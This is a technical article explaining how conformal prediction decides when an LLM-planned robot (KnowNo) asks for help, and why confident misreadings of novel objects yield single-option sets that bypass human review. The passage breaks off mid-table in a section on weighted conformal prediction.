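# Why a confidently wrong model yields small conformal sets on novel inputs

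## How conformal prediction tells a robot when to ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a machine-learning model's output into a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It sizes the set so that the correct answer falls inside it in a chosen share of cases, such as 85 or 90 percent. Roboticists have used it to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction immediately or check with a person first.

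In the standard example, a person in a kitchen tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this case to introduce KnowNo, a system in which a large language model plans the robot's actions and a conformal threshold determines when the robot asks for help.

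### From confidence to a set of options

A planner of this kind assigns a probability, called the model confidence, to each option in a list of candidate actions. This probability usually comes from a softmax, the last operation in many neural networks, which converts raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. We write x for the input (here the scene and the instruction), y for an option, and f(x)_y for the model's confidence in that option.

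A model's confidence can differ from its accuracy, so it can assign 0.9 to answers that are correct six times in ten. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats softmax outputs as a heuristic notion of uncertainty that may be badly off. An engineer who programmed the robot to act whenever confidence passed 0.9 would therefore not know what error rate to expect.

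Conformal prediction replaces the guessed cut-off with one measured on past examples. The engineer keeps N labeled examples out of training and uses them as a calibration set. For a household robot, each example is a scene with an instruction and a list of candidate actions, and a person has marked the correct action. Each example then receives a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct option fits the input according to the model:

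s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y

The score is close to 0 when the model assigned nearly all its confidence to the right action and close to 1 when it assigned nearly all of it to other actions.

Next the engineer chooses a tolerated error rate ε and takes the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest of the N scores as the threshold q̂. The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 400 calibration examples and ε = 0.15, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If ε is so small that the rank exceeds N, the threshold is infinite and no option is excluded.

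In a new case, the correct action is not labeled, so the program scores every possible action and keeps those with a score of at most q̂, or equivalently, a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. These actions form the prediction set. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct action.

A worked version of the microwave case has a confidence cut-off of 0.21, which corresponds to q̂ = 0.79:

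| Candidate action | Model confidence | Nonconformity score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put plastic bowl in microwave | 0.44 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Put metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Put plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |
| Put metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

Two options remain in the set, so the robot asks which bowl the person wants. If only one had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

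### Why coverage holds for any model

The coverage guarantee is based on how scores rank. The prediction set includes the correct option for a new case exactly when that option's score is no larger than q̂, which is itself one of the calibration scores. Coverage therefore depends only on the new score's rank among the N calibration scores.

The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. In practice, if someone shuffled the new case in among the calibration examples, no statistical property would distinguish it from them.

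A small example shows how this yields coverage. Take nine calibration examples and ε = 0.2. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine scores. Now add the new case's score to make ten. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the order. It holds one of the lowest eight with probability 8/10, and in all of those cases it lies at or below the threshold. For general N, and scores without ties, the same reasoning gives

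P(correct option in the set) = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ / (N+1) ≥ 1 − ε

Ties can only raise coverage. Without them, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(N+1), or about a quarter of a percentage point for 400 examples, so the method does not pad the sets far beyond what the target requires.

This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate, only to stay unchanged once calibration begins. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that coverage holds even when the model fits the data extremely poorly and the sample is small. A poor model does make the sets less useful. In the extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates give, the scores are pure noise, and each set is a random selection of the possible answers, large enough to include the correct one as often as promised. On cases like those in the calibration set, a poor model leads to a looser threshold, so the robot asks for help more often.

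The probability in the formula is an average over every calibration set the engineer might have collected and every new case that might come up. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. It doesn't guarantee coverage for any one input or kind of input. Angelopoulos and Bates note that sets built with the score 1 − f(x)_y tend to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

### The KnowNo procedure

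KnowNo applies this method to a language model that plans in words. The main obstacle is getting a usable confidence score from the model. A language model assigns a sentence the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer sentences tend to score lower regardless of how good the plan is. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice question.

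The robot's software prompts a language model with the person's instruction, a few examples from other scenarios, and a description of the scene, usually from an object detector. The model writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", to cover anything the model didn't propose, and shuffles the order so that an answer's position does not favor it.

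A second prompt lists the five lettered options and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The software reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token, then normalizes the five probabilities and uses them as the confidences. Because every answer is now one token long, differences in length no longer affect the confidences.

The threshold from the calibration set then filters the five options, and those that remain form the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot executes that action through a separate low-level controller. Otherwise, including when no option reaches the threshold, it asks a person for help. The person sees the remaining options, often phrased as an ordinary question, and picks the right one. If the right one is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action. If the right option is not in the set,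 the person halts the robot.

Many household tasks take several steps, and what the robot does at one step affects what it encounters at the next, so the steps of a task are not independent examples. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. A task's score is 1 minus the lowest confidence the model assigned to a correct action at any step, and the resulting threshold applies at every step. Later planners have kept this design. For example, *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for robot planning, uses the same procedure, including the worst-step score.

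A robot in someone's kitchen also has only one calibration set, so its coverage can fall below the target even if the average over possible sets meets it. Coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a known Beta distribution. Ren and colleagues use this distribution to calibrate somewhat more strictly than the target, so that the target holds with 99 percent probability over the choice of calibration set. With their 400 examples and a target of 85 percent, this means calibrating at about 89 percent, which moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to about the 357th.

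KnowNo is designed to keep the prediction sets small as well as to provide coverage, because a robot that always asked for help could reach any success rate but would be useless. In tests, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods it was compared with. The theoretical support for small sets is weaker than for coverage, because the sets have the smallest possible average size only if the model's confidences equal the true conditional probabilities of the options. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be a good approximation for large language models.

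### What the task-success guarantee assumes

Ren and colleagues use coverage to derive a guarantee that the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks. When the set contains the correct action, the robot takes it unaided if it is the only member, and otherwise a person selects it. The robot fails only when the set omits the correct action, and coverage limits how often that happens. The guarantee counts all such failures alike, but they differ in whether a person can intervene. A person sees any faulty set with two or more members and can stop the robot, whereas the robot acts on a faulty set with one member without asking anyone.

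Getting from coverage to completed tasks depends on conditions that a real kitchen may not meet. One is that the calibration scenarios and the new ones must be independent draws from the same distribution over environments, instructions and goals. The designers need not know this distribution, but they must be able to sample from it. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues wrote the distribution themselves and drew scenarios at random. For a future home robot, they imagine collecting examples on site, with the owner stating what he or she really wanted. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, observe that data is generally not independent and identically distributed when an agent interacts with an environment over many steps. Calibrating on whole tasks deals with the dependence between steps, but if the tasks themselves change, the guarantee no longer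 applies as stated.

The scene description must also be correct. KnowNo's language model receives the scene as a written list of objects, and it computes its confidences as if that list were correct. Ren and colleagues call this assumption, together with the assumption that the robot can execute its plans, the primary limitation of their work. In a sorting task with toy food, the object detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty, both dark, so the researchers changed the scenarios to keep such items from appearing together. Newer systems still make similar errors. Infobae's *Un nuevo sistema del MIT permite que los robots detecten y corrijan* (2026) describes a robot memory built at MIT in which a vision-language model, which describes images in words, recorded a gray chimney on a roof as a squirrel. The wrong label could stay in memory as the robot moved on.

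The human helper must be faithful, meaning that they understand the question and pick the correct option whenever the set contains it. KnowNo does not model distracted or mistaken helpers.

Finally, the robot must be able to do what the plan requires. In the kitchen trials, the plan was right 87 percent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) call the assumption of perfect execution unrealistic in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system applies conformal prediction to the predicted outcomes of the robot's movements and includes a "none of the above" option. If only that option remains in the set, the robot asks for help with the skill rather than asking what the person meant.

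### Ambiguous instructions and novel inputs

KnowNo's designers focused on uncertainty about what a speaker means. Their test instructions call a bowl a "receptacle", ask for "a few blocks", or ask the robot to put one object "next to" another when the speaker has a certain side in mind. In one, the counter holds an apple and bottled water, and the person says that "it" is rotten and should be thrown away. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) describes the technique as quantifying "the fuzziness of human language". In many of these cases, the robot has an adequate description of the scene and only needs to know what the speaker intends, which it can learn by asking a short question.

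A novel input is of a kind that is absent or very rare in the training and calibration data, though its wording may be perfectly clear. Suppose the only bowl on the counter is steel under a glaze that looks like ceramic, and the planner has no experience of such bowls. "Place the bowl in the microwave" now has only one reading, so asking which bowl the person means would achieve nothing. The robot should still ask whether this bowl is safe, because it does not belong in a microwave. If the model treats the bowl as ordinary ceramic and gives high confidence to heating it, the case is a confident misreading. The mistake can arise in the planner or earlier, in the software that describes the scene.

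Researchers often describe this contrast as aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the case itself, versus epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. The boundary is less firm than the terms suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that the epistemic uncertainty of the same simple example can be nearly maximal or nearly minimal, depending on which accepted definition is used. They also point out that uncertainty from an unclear request, normally considered aleatoric, becomes reducible once the system can ask a follow-up question, and they propose treating underspecified requests as a separate category.

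The distinction is useful for robot planners even without agreed definitions, and later work uses it. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates a task's clarity separately from its familiarity. It criticizes KnowNo and a successor, *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), for overlooking distinct sources of uncertainty. *Introspective Planning* keeps the conformal rule but uses a wider range of bowl cases. In some, safety knowledge settles an ambiguous request, as when one bowl is metal and the other plastic. In others, several choices remain open even after safety is considered. Other instructions are unambiguous but dangerous, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave". The paper counts needless questions separately from cases in which the robot is certain and wrong, because a planner that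 rarely asks may be either capable or overconfident.

KnowNo's help rule depends only on how many options remain after the threshold is applied. The robot therefore asks for help with an unfamiliar bowl only if the bowl changes the model's confidences enough to leave either no options or more than one.

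## How a confident misreading produces a set with one option

A robot that follows KnowNo's rule acts alone when the prediction set contains exactly one option. Whether it does depends on the threshold q̂, which stays fixed after calibration, and on the model's confidence in each option in the current scene. It does not depend on which option is correct, so a model that confidently picks the wrong action produces a one-option set, just as it would if the action were right.

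### The singleton condition

The set is a singleton exactly when the top option's confidence reaches 1 − q̂ and the runner-up's does not.

Call the top confidence p. Because the confidences sum to one, the other options share 1 − p among them, and no single one can have more than that. If p is greater than q̂, then 1 − p is less than 1 − q̂, so every other option falls short. Hence:

if p > q̂ and p ≥ 1 − q̂, the set contains only the top option

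When the threshold is 0.5 or more, the first inequality implies the second. When it is below 0.5, an option enters the set only if it has more than half of the total confidence, so no set can contain two options.

Suppose an engineer calibrates a kitchen robot on 19 labeled examples with a tolerated error rate of ε = 0.15. The rank is ⌈20 × 0.85⌉ = 17, so the threshold is the 17th smallest score. Let the scores, in order, be:

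0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.50, 0.56, **0.62**, 0.71, 0.80

The threshold is 0.62, and an option needs a confidence of at least 0.38. Any top confidence above 0.62 guarantees a singleton. Now a person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" in three different scenes (the figures are illustrative):

| Scene | Confidences, highest first | Options in the set | What the robot does |
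|---|---|---|---|
| Two plastic bowls | 0.48, 0.44, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | Asks which bowl |
| One plastic bowl | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | Heats the bowl, correctly |
| One steel bowl under a ceramic-looking glaze | 0.93, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | Heats the bowl, wrongly |

In the steel-bowl scene, the model assigns 0.93 confidence to heating the bowl and 0.03 to leaving it on the counter, which is the right action. Judged by confidence alone, this is the clearest of the three scenes. The robot asks for help only when there are two plastic bowls. It heats the steel bowl without asking because the model treats it as ordinary ceramic, and neural networks can be this confident about objects unlike any in their training data.

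### Why the high score of the right action goes unnoticed

*Conformal Prediction without Nonconformity Scores* (Hanselle, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a nonconformity score measures how atypical an input is when paired with a possible answer. A strange object can therefore still score low with some answers. The steel bowl paired with heating scores 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, which is lower than 14 of the 19 calibration scores. The steel bowl paired with staying on the counter scores 0.97, which is higher than all of them.

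Anyone who knew that the 0.97 score belonged to the correct action could see the mistake, but outside calibration there is no label to identify the correct action. The program computes a score for each of the five actions, and four are high, as they are whenever the model strongly favors one option. In the plastic-bowl scene, the third-ranked action also scores 0.97, but that high score is appropriate because the action is wrong.

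Hanselle and colleagues present conformal prediction as a set of hypothesis tests, one for each option, in which the hypothesis is that the option is correct. Each option receives a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the option's score) / (N + 1)

An option stays in the set unless its p-value is too low. Heating the steel bowl has a p-value of (1 + 14)/20 = 0.75. Heating the plastic bowl, with a score of 0.10, has a p-value of (1 + 13)/20 = 0.70, so the dangerous action passes by a slightly wider margin than the safe one. Leaving the steel bowl on the counter has a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05 and drops out. The tests limit how often, on average, the correct option drops out, but not how often a wrong option stays in.

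### What a looser threshold would cost

Loosening the threshold enough to include the right action for the steel bowl would make the robot ask a needless question about an ordinary plastic bowl. The right action for the steel bowl has a confidence of 0.03, so q̂ would have to be at least 0.97. At that setting, the set for the plastic-bowl scene would contain three options, with confidences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03.

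No threshold makes the robot ask about the steel bowl and stay silent about the plastic one. As long as the top option is in the set, the robot asks for help exactly when the second-highest confidence reaches 1 − q̂, and that confidence is lower for the steel bowl. Raising q̂ therefore triggers the needless question first. The runner-up in the plastic-bowl scene has a confidence of 0.05 and enters the set once q̂ reaches 0.95, before the steel-bowl set changes. Lowering q̂ far enough would empty both sets and send both cases to a person, but the plastic-bowl set empties when q̂ drops below 0.10 and the steel-bowl set only when it drops below 0.07.

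The engineer also can't set the threshold q̂ freely, because for any ε of at least 0.05 it must be one of the calibration scores. With ε = 0.10 it is the 18th smallest score, 0.71, and with ε = 0.05 it is the largest, 0.80. At 0.80, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.20 to enter the set, and the robot still heats the steel bowl. Below ε = 0.05 the threshold is infinite, and the robot asks about everything.

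For q̂ to reach 0.97 at ε = 0.15, at least three of the 19 calibration scores would have to be 0.97 or higher. With KnowNo's 400 examples, where the threshold is the 341st smallest score, at least 60 would have to be that high. The model would have to assign the correct action a probability of 0.03 or less in about 15 percent of the calibration examples. Mistakes that it makes only on novel inputs cannot raise q̂ to 0.97, because such inputs are absent or very rare in the calibration set.

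### Transforming the score

One could also change the formula to penalize low confidence more. For instance, dividing each option's score by the model's confidence in that option gives (1 − f(x)_y) / f(x)_y, which grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero. The score for leaving the steel bowl on the counter rises from 0.97 to about 32.

This has no effect on any set. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, proves the general result in a few lines. Let g be any strictly increasing function, k the rank that fixes the threshold, and S₍ₖ₎ the k-th smallest calibration score. Since g preserves order, the k-th smallest transformed score is g(S₍ₖ₎), and this becomes the new threshold. An option now enters the set if

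g(s(x, y)) ≤ g(S₍ₖ₎)

which holds exactly when s(x, y) ≤ S₍ₖ₎, the original condition. In the kitchen example, the threshold moves from 0.62 to 1.63, heating the steel bowl scores 0.08, and the set still contains only that action.

Conformal prediction thus uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. Hanselle and colleagues therefore learn the order directly, from judgments of which of two input-answer pairs fits better. To catch the mistake about the steel bowl, a method would have to move the pair "this bowl, heating" toward the badly fitting end of the order. Applying the same increasing function to the scores for all inputs cannot do this, but *On training locally adaptive CP* (2023) points out that a transformation that varies with the input can change the sets.

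### One temperature for all inputs

Engineers often correct overconfident classifiers by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw outputs (logits) by a temperature T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the confidences, and one below 1 sharpens them. Engineers choose T using labeled data so that confidence better matches accuracy.

The proof above does not cover temperature scaling. An option's new confidence depends on its competitors' confidences as well as its own, so changing the temperature can reorder scores between inputs and alter some sets. With the score 1 − f(x)_y, the changes are small. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested six combinations of image classifier and dataset. The fitted temperature was above 1 in all six, so every classifier had been overconfident. For one classifier that sorts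 photographs into 100 classes, scaling changed the average set size only from 1.62 to 1.57. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found a negligible effect for this score.

The kitchen example shows why softer confidences don't necessarily lead to more questions. With T = 2, the confidence in heating the steel bowl falls from 0.93 to 0.65, and the confidence in heating the plastic one falls from 0.90 to 0.61. The confidences in the calibration examples soften too, so the threshold must be recomputed. Suppose the example that sets it had confidences of 0.55, 0.38, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, with the correct action in second place. That action drops from 0.38 to 0.34, and if the example keeps its rank, 0.34 is the new threshold. The two plastic bowls, now at 0.38 and 0.36, both qualify. Each of the other scenes still has a single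 option.

Temperature scaling also preserves the order of options within a scene, so heating the steel bowl still ranks first. The engineer chose T to correct average overconfidence on labeled data and applies it to every input, without identifying those the model has misread.

### Scores that add up confidences

Adaptive prediction sets use a different score. The program ranks the options by confidence and gives each one the sum of all confidences from the top of the ranking down to and including its own. The purpose is to bring coverage closer to the target for different kinds of input, at the cost of larger sets. Dabah and Tirer write the size of the resulting set as

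L = min{ l : f₍₁₎ + … + f₍ₗ₎ ≥ q̂ }

where f₍ₗ₎ is the l-th highest confidence. The program takes options in order and stops once the running total reaches the threshold. If the top confidence alone reaches it, L equals 1 and no second option enters.

The adaptive score needs its own calibration, which might give a threshold of 0.88. With two plastic bowls, the running total is 0.48, then 0.92, so the set has two options and the robot asks. With the single plastic bowl or the steel bowl, the first option alone passes the threshold, at 0.90 and 0.93 respectively, so each set has one option. A regularized version of the method penalizes options far down the ranking, which can only make it harder for them to enter. Leaving out calibration doesn't help either. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated method, Simple Set, that adds options until their total confidence exceeds 1 −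 ε. For ε = 0.15, the total must exceed 0.85, and the 0.93 for heating the steel bowl already does.

The usual rule keeps every option that scores at most q̂. Applied literally to the adaptive score, it would leave both single-bowl scenes with empty sets, because their top options score 0.90 and 0.93, above the threshold of 0.88. In the two-bowl scene, it would keep only the top option, which scores 0.48. A robot that asked for help on empty sets would then ask about the obvious case and choose between the two plastic bowls on its own. The running-total rule avoids this by including the option that brings the total to the threshold.

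Some papers, including *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), use a randomized score that multiplies the last confidence in the sum by a random number u between 0 and 1. When p exceeds q̂, the second option stays out of the set for every value of u, because it scores at least p. The top option scores u × p, which exceeds q̂ with probability 1 − q̂/p, and the set is then empty. If the threshold is again 0.88, the steel-bowl set is empty about 5 percent of the time and the plastic-bowl set about 2 percent. A rule that sends empty sets to a person would catch a few misreadings, but only because of the random draw.

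Temperature affects adaptive sets much more than sets built with 1 − f(x)_y. For the 100-class classifier mentioned above, Dabah and Tirer found that temperature scaling raised the average size of adaptive sets from 5.31 options to 9.14. When Xi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 for one network on ImageNet photographs, the average set shrank from about 20 options to 5. The network ranked the classes the same way at both temperatures, so the sets shrank only because its confidences were sharper.

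A higher temperature can therefore make the robot ask about the steel bowl, but also about the plastic bowl. Suppose the example that fixes the adaptive threshold had confidences of 0.55, 0.33, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, with the correct action second. With T = 2, its score falls from 0.88 to 0.69. The top confidences for the steel bowl (0.65) and the plastic bowl (0.61) no longer reach the threshold, so a second option enters each set and the robot now asks in all three scenes.

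Other researchers aim for more singletons, since a set with several options often requires a person's attention. Ren and colleagues suggest this as future work for robots, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) introduces a score designed to do it. The method gives each set a small penalty λ for every option, adds a penalty of 1 if the set has more than one option, and weighs the total penalty against the model's total confidence in the set's options. An option's score is the smallest weight on confidence at which the best set includes that option. In tests on images and on multiple-choice questions for language models, the method increased the frequency of singletons, sometimes by over 20 percent, with little effect on average set size.

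In the kitchen example with λ = 0.1, the two-bowl scene gains more options once the threshold passes about 2.4, the plastic-bowl scene at 14, and the steel-bowl scene at 20. The steel-bowl scene is again the last in which the robot would ask for help. Coverage counts all faulty sets alike, so even when it is maintained, the robot can make more mistakes without asking for help if more sets contain only one option.

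All the scores in this comparison get their information about the scene only from the model's confidences. If the steel bowl had produced the same five confidences as the plastic one, each score would give both scenes the same set, apart from the effect of random draws. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) attributes misleadingly small sets to this reliance on softmax probabilities and adjusts each score with another quantity computed from the individual input.

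### Empty sets

The model gives no class high confidence on some novel inputs. For example, an unfamiliar kitchen appliance might yield confidences of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. None reaches the 0.38 threshold, so the prediction set is empty.

Ren and colleagues give two versions of the help rule, which differ when the set is empty, as it is for the unfamiliar appliance. In the caption to their opening illustration, the robot asks for help if the set has more than one option. In their text and algorithm, it asks unless the set has exactly one option, so it would ask about the appliance. Under the caption's rule it would not ask, and the programmer would have to decide what it does instead. If it falls back on the top option, it acts on a confidence of 0.30.

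Empty sets occur when a classifier is more accurate than the coverage target requires. One of Dabah and Tirer's classifiers was right 94.6 percent of the time on a ten-class task, while the target was 90 percent. To come down to 90 percent coverage, the method had to leave out some correct top answers. The average set held 0.91 options, which means at least 9 percent of the sets were empty.

The same can happen with a capable planner on familiar tasks. Once q̂ falls below 0.5, no set can contain more than one option, so a robot that asks only when it has several options never asks. The rule in KnowNo's algorithm then becomes a cut-off, and the robot asks when its top confidence is below 1 − q̂. It therefore asks when the model is undecided, but it doesn't ask about the steel bowl unless the cut-off is above 0.93.

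### A correct action missing from the list

So far the right action has been among the five options. The language model proposes four of these, which Ren and colleagues describe as representatives of the answers it gives the most weight. If the model mistakes the steel bowl for ceramic, it may propose four ways of heating the bowl and omit the option of leaving it on the counter.

The correct answer is then the fifth option, "an option not listed here", which helps only if it enters the set. That requires a confidence of at least 0.38. But the same model scores the fifth option and heating the bowl in the same scene, so if it gives 0.93 to heating, at most 0.07 is left for the fifth option. The fifth option therefore protects against an incomplete list only when the model considers it reasonably likely that the list is incomplete.

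Some of the confidence in "an option not listed here" can also come from a bias toward its letter, E. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, they found a marked bias toward the last two letters, D and E, and against A and B. The system still met its target for correct plans, but the robot needed help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. A bias toward E would cause requests for help that are unrelated to whether the scene is unfamiliar.

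### Plans with several steps

In a longer task, one confident misreading is enough to cause a failure. Suppose the correct actions in a four-step task receive confidences of 0.95, 0.91, 0.03 and 0.94, and at the third step the model gives 0.93 to heating the steel bowl. The robot then heats the bowl without asking. The whole task gets a score of 0.97 because the score depends only on the worst step, however well the model does at the other three.

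Questions at other steps don't help either, because each one covers only the options at that step. In Ren and colleagues' trials with toy food, which had a target of 75 percent success, the robot asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials. A robot can therefore ask for help often during a task and still not ask at the step it has misread.

A longer plan is more likely to contain a confident misreading. If each step had an independent 2 percent chance of one, a ten-step task would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If the calibration tasks had the same problem, about 18 percent of their scores would be very high. This exceeds the tolerated 15 percent, so the threshold would tend to rise until the robot asked for help at most of the steps. If the misreadings come only from objects missing from the calibration tasks,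 the threshold does not change.

Ren and colleagues calibrate on sequences in which every earlier action was correct, and they note that an incorrect action may shift the distribution of later scenes. After the robot has started the microwave with a steel bowl inside, it plans its next step in a situation the calibration tasks did not include.

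## What the coverage guarantee promises on novel inputs

A robot that heats the steel bowl without asking has not violated the coverage guarantee. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it concerns average coverage across scenes, so it can hold even if the robot mishandles every unusual bowl. It no longer applies once the robot meets objects that the calibration scenes could not have contained.

### A rare kind of input inside a valid average

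Suppose that 10 percent of a robot's cases involve bowls that its model misreads, both in calibration and in use. If the prediction sets contain the correct action in 95 percent of the other cases and never for the misread bowls, coverage is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.855

This meets a target of 85 percent. Exchangeability holds and the theorem is correct, yet the correct action is missing for every misread bowl.

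Calibration tends to produce this split by itself. Suppose 40 of 400 calibration examples show misread bowls and score 0.97 or more, while the other 360 score lower. With ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st smallest score. The misread bowls rank 361st to 400th, so an ordinary example sets the threshold, and an ordinary new case falls at or below it with probability 341/361, or about 94 percent. Including the misread bowls raises the threshold, but this increases coverage only for ordinary cases.

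Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the starker example of a model that memorized 90 percent of the population during training and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90 percent coverage by including the right answer for every memorized case and missing it for all the others.

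The overall target does imply something about large groups. If a group makes up a share π of all cases, its coverage is lowest when every other case is covered, which gives

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − ε/π

With ε = 0.15, a group that makes up 30 percent of cases has at least 50 percent coverage. For a group of 15 percent or less, the bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees no coverage. An engineer could lower ε to 0.05, which would raise the minimum coverage for a 10 percent group to 50 percent, but the robot would then ask more questions about ordinary scenes. The bound would also apply only if the group were as common in calibration as in use.

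### Coverage for each individual input

A guarantee for the steel bowl itself would have to hold for every input x separately:

P(correct option in the set | input = x) ≥ 1 − ε for every x

Statisticians call this conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied its limits. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of the result, conditional coverage generally cannot be guaranteed from a finite sample without strong assumptions about the data, unless the sets are trivially large.

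A finite calibration set contains almost no information about any single scene. For any scene x and option y, however implausible, there could be a second household that differs from the first only in a tiny region of scenes around x, where y is correct. If the region is small enough, 400 calibration examples will almost certainly include none from it. The calibration data then look the same in both households, so the method returns the same set for x. Since the guarantee must also hold at x in the second household, that set has to include y at least 85 percent of the time.

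The same argument works for every y. With five options, each would have to be in the set with probability at least 0.85, so the set would contain at least 4.25 options on average. A robot using such sets would ask about nearly everything. The argument fails if scenes come from a short list and repeat exactly, because the engineer could then calibrate each scene separately. But camera images and spoken instructions rarely repeat exactly.

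A common compromise is to calibrate by group, with separate thresholds for metal bowls, ceramic bowls and so on. At ε = 0.15, a group with fewer than six calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so the robot would ask for help with every case in that group. But this depends on the software assigning each case to the right group. If it classifies a steel bowl as ceramic, it will use the ceramic threshold. A later section discusses whether any system can detect which inputs are new.

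### New inputs that were never in the calibration set

Now suppose the engineer calibrates only on familiar scenes, and 10 percent of the cases in use are of a new kind. The sets cover familiar cases at the promised 85 percent. If they contain the correct action for 20 percent of the new ones, overall coverage is

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.785

Coverage is 78.5 percent instead of the promised 85 percent. Unlike in the earlier calculation, the calibration examples include no misread bowls to loosen the threshold, so extra coverage on familiar cases doesn't offset the misses on new ones. The new inputs are a tenth of all cases but account for 8 of the 21.5 percentage points of missed coverage, more than a third.

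### How far coverage can fall

The loss of coverage has a simple upper limit. Let P be the distribution of calibration cases, including their correct answers, and Q the distribution of cases in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

For a fixed calibration set, "the prediction set contains the correct option" is one such event. Its probability under Q can be lower than under P by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives

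coverage in use ≥ 1 − ε − TV(P, Q)

In the example, 10 percent of the cases in use are of a kind that never occurs under P, and the rest follow P. The distance is therefore 0.10, and the bound guarantees at least 75 percent coverage. Actual coverage is higher, at 78.5 percent, because the sets cover some of the new cases and still cover 85 percent of the familiar ones. If the robot moved to a workshop where everything was new, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee no coverage.

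Evaluating the bound requires knowing how common the new inputs will be and how much they overlap with the old ones, which the engineer doesn't know before deployment. A sample of scenes from the new household would not be enough to estimate this. Two finite collections of photographs usually have no image in common, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 even when both came from the same kitchen. Any better estimate needs assumptions about which scenes count as similar.

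The engineer could instead compare the scores of the correct options, which is much easier because each score is a single number. But this requires knowing the correct options in the new household, and an engineer who knows them can count how often the sets include them without using a bound. Even that count would need about 160 labeled cases for a drop from 85 to 78.5 percent to equal two standard errors.

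### Weighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore coverage under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. The steel bowl seems to fit this description, since it never belonged in a microwave and only the chance of encountering such a bowl has changed.

Their method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each input a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

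w(x) = (probability density of x in use) / (probability density of x in calibration)

An input that is three times as common in use as in calibration has a weight of 3. The program then gives each calibration score sᵢ a share of the total weight, including the weight of the new input x:

pᵢ(x) = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x)]

The new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest calibration score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − ε:

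q̂(x) = min{ t : sum of pᵢ(x) over all i with sᵢ ≤ t is at least 1 − ε }

If the calibration scores together carry less than the required weight, the threshold is infinite and the set includes every option. With equal weights, each share is 1/(N+1), and the formula gives the ordinary threshold.

Suppose each of the 19 calibration inputs in the kitchen example has weight 1. Their scores then make up 19/(19 + w(x)) of the total weight. This fraction drops below 0.85 once w(x) exceeds about 3.35.

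| Weight of the new input | Threshold at ε = 0.15 | Set for the steel bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0.62 (17th score) | Heating only |
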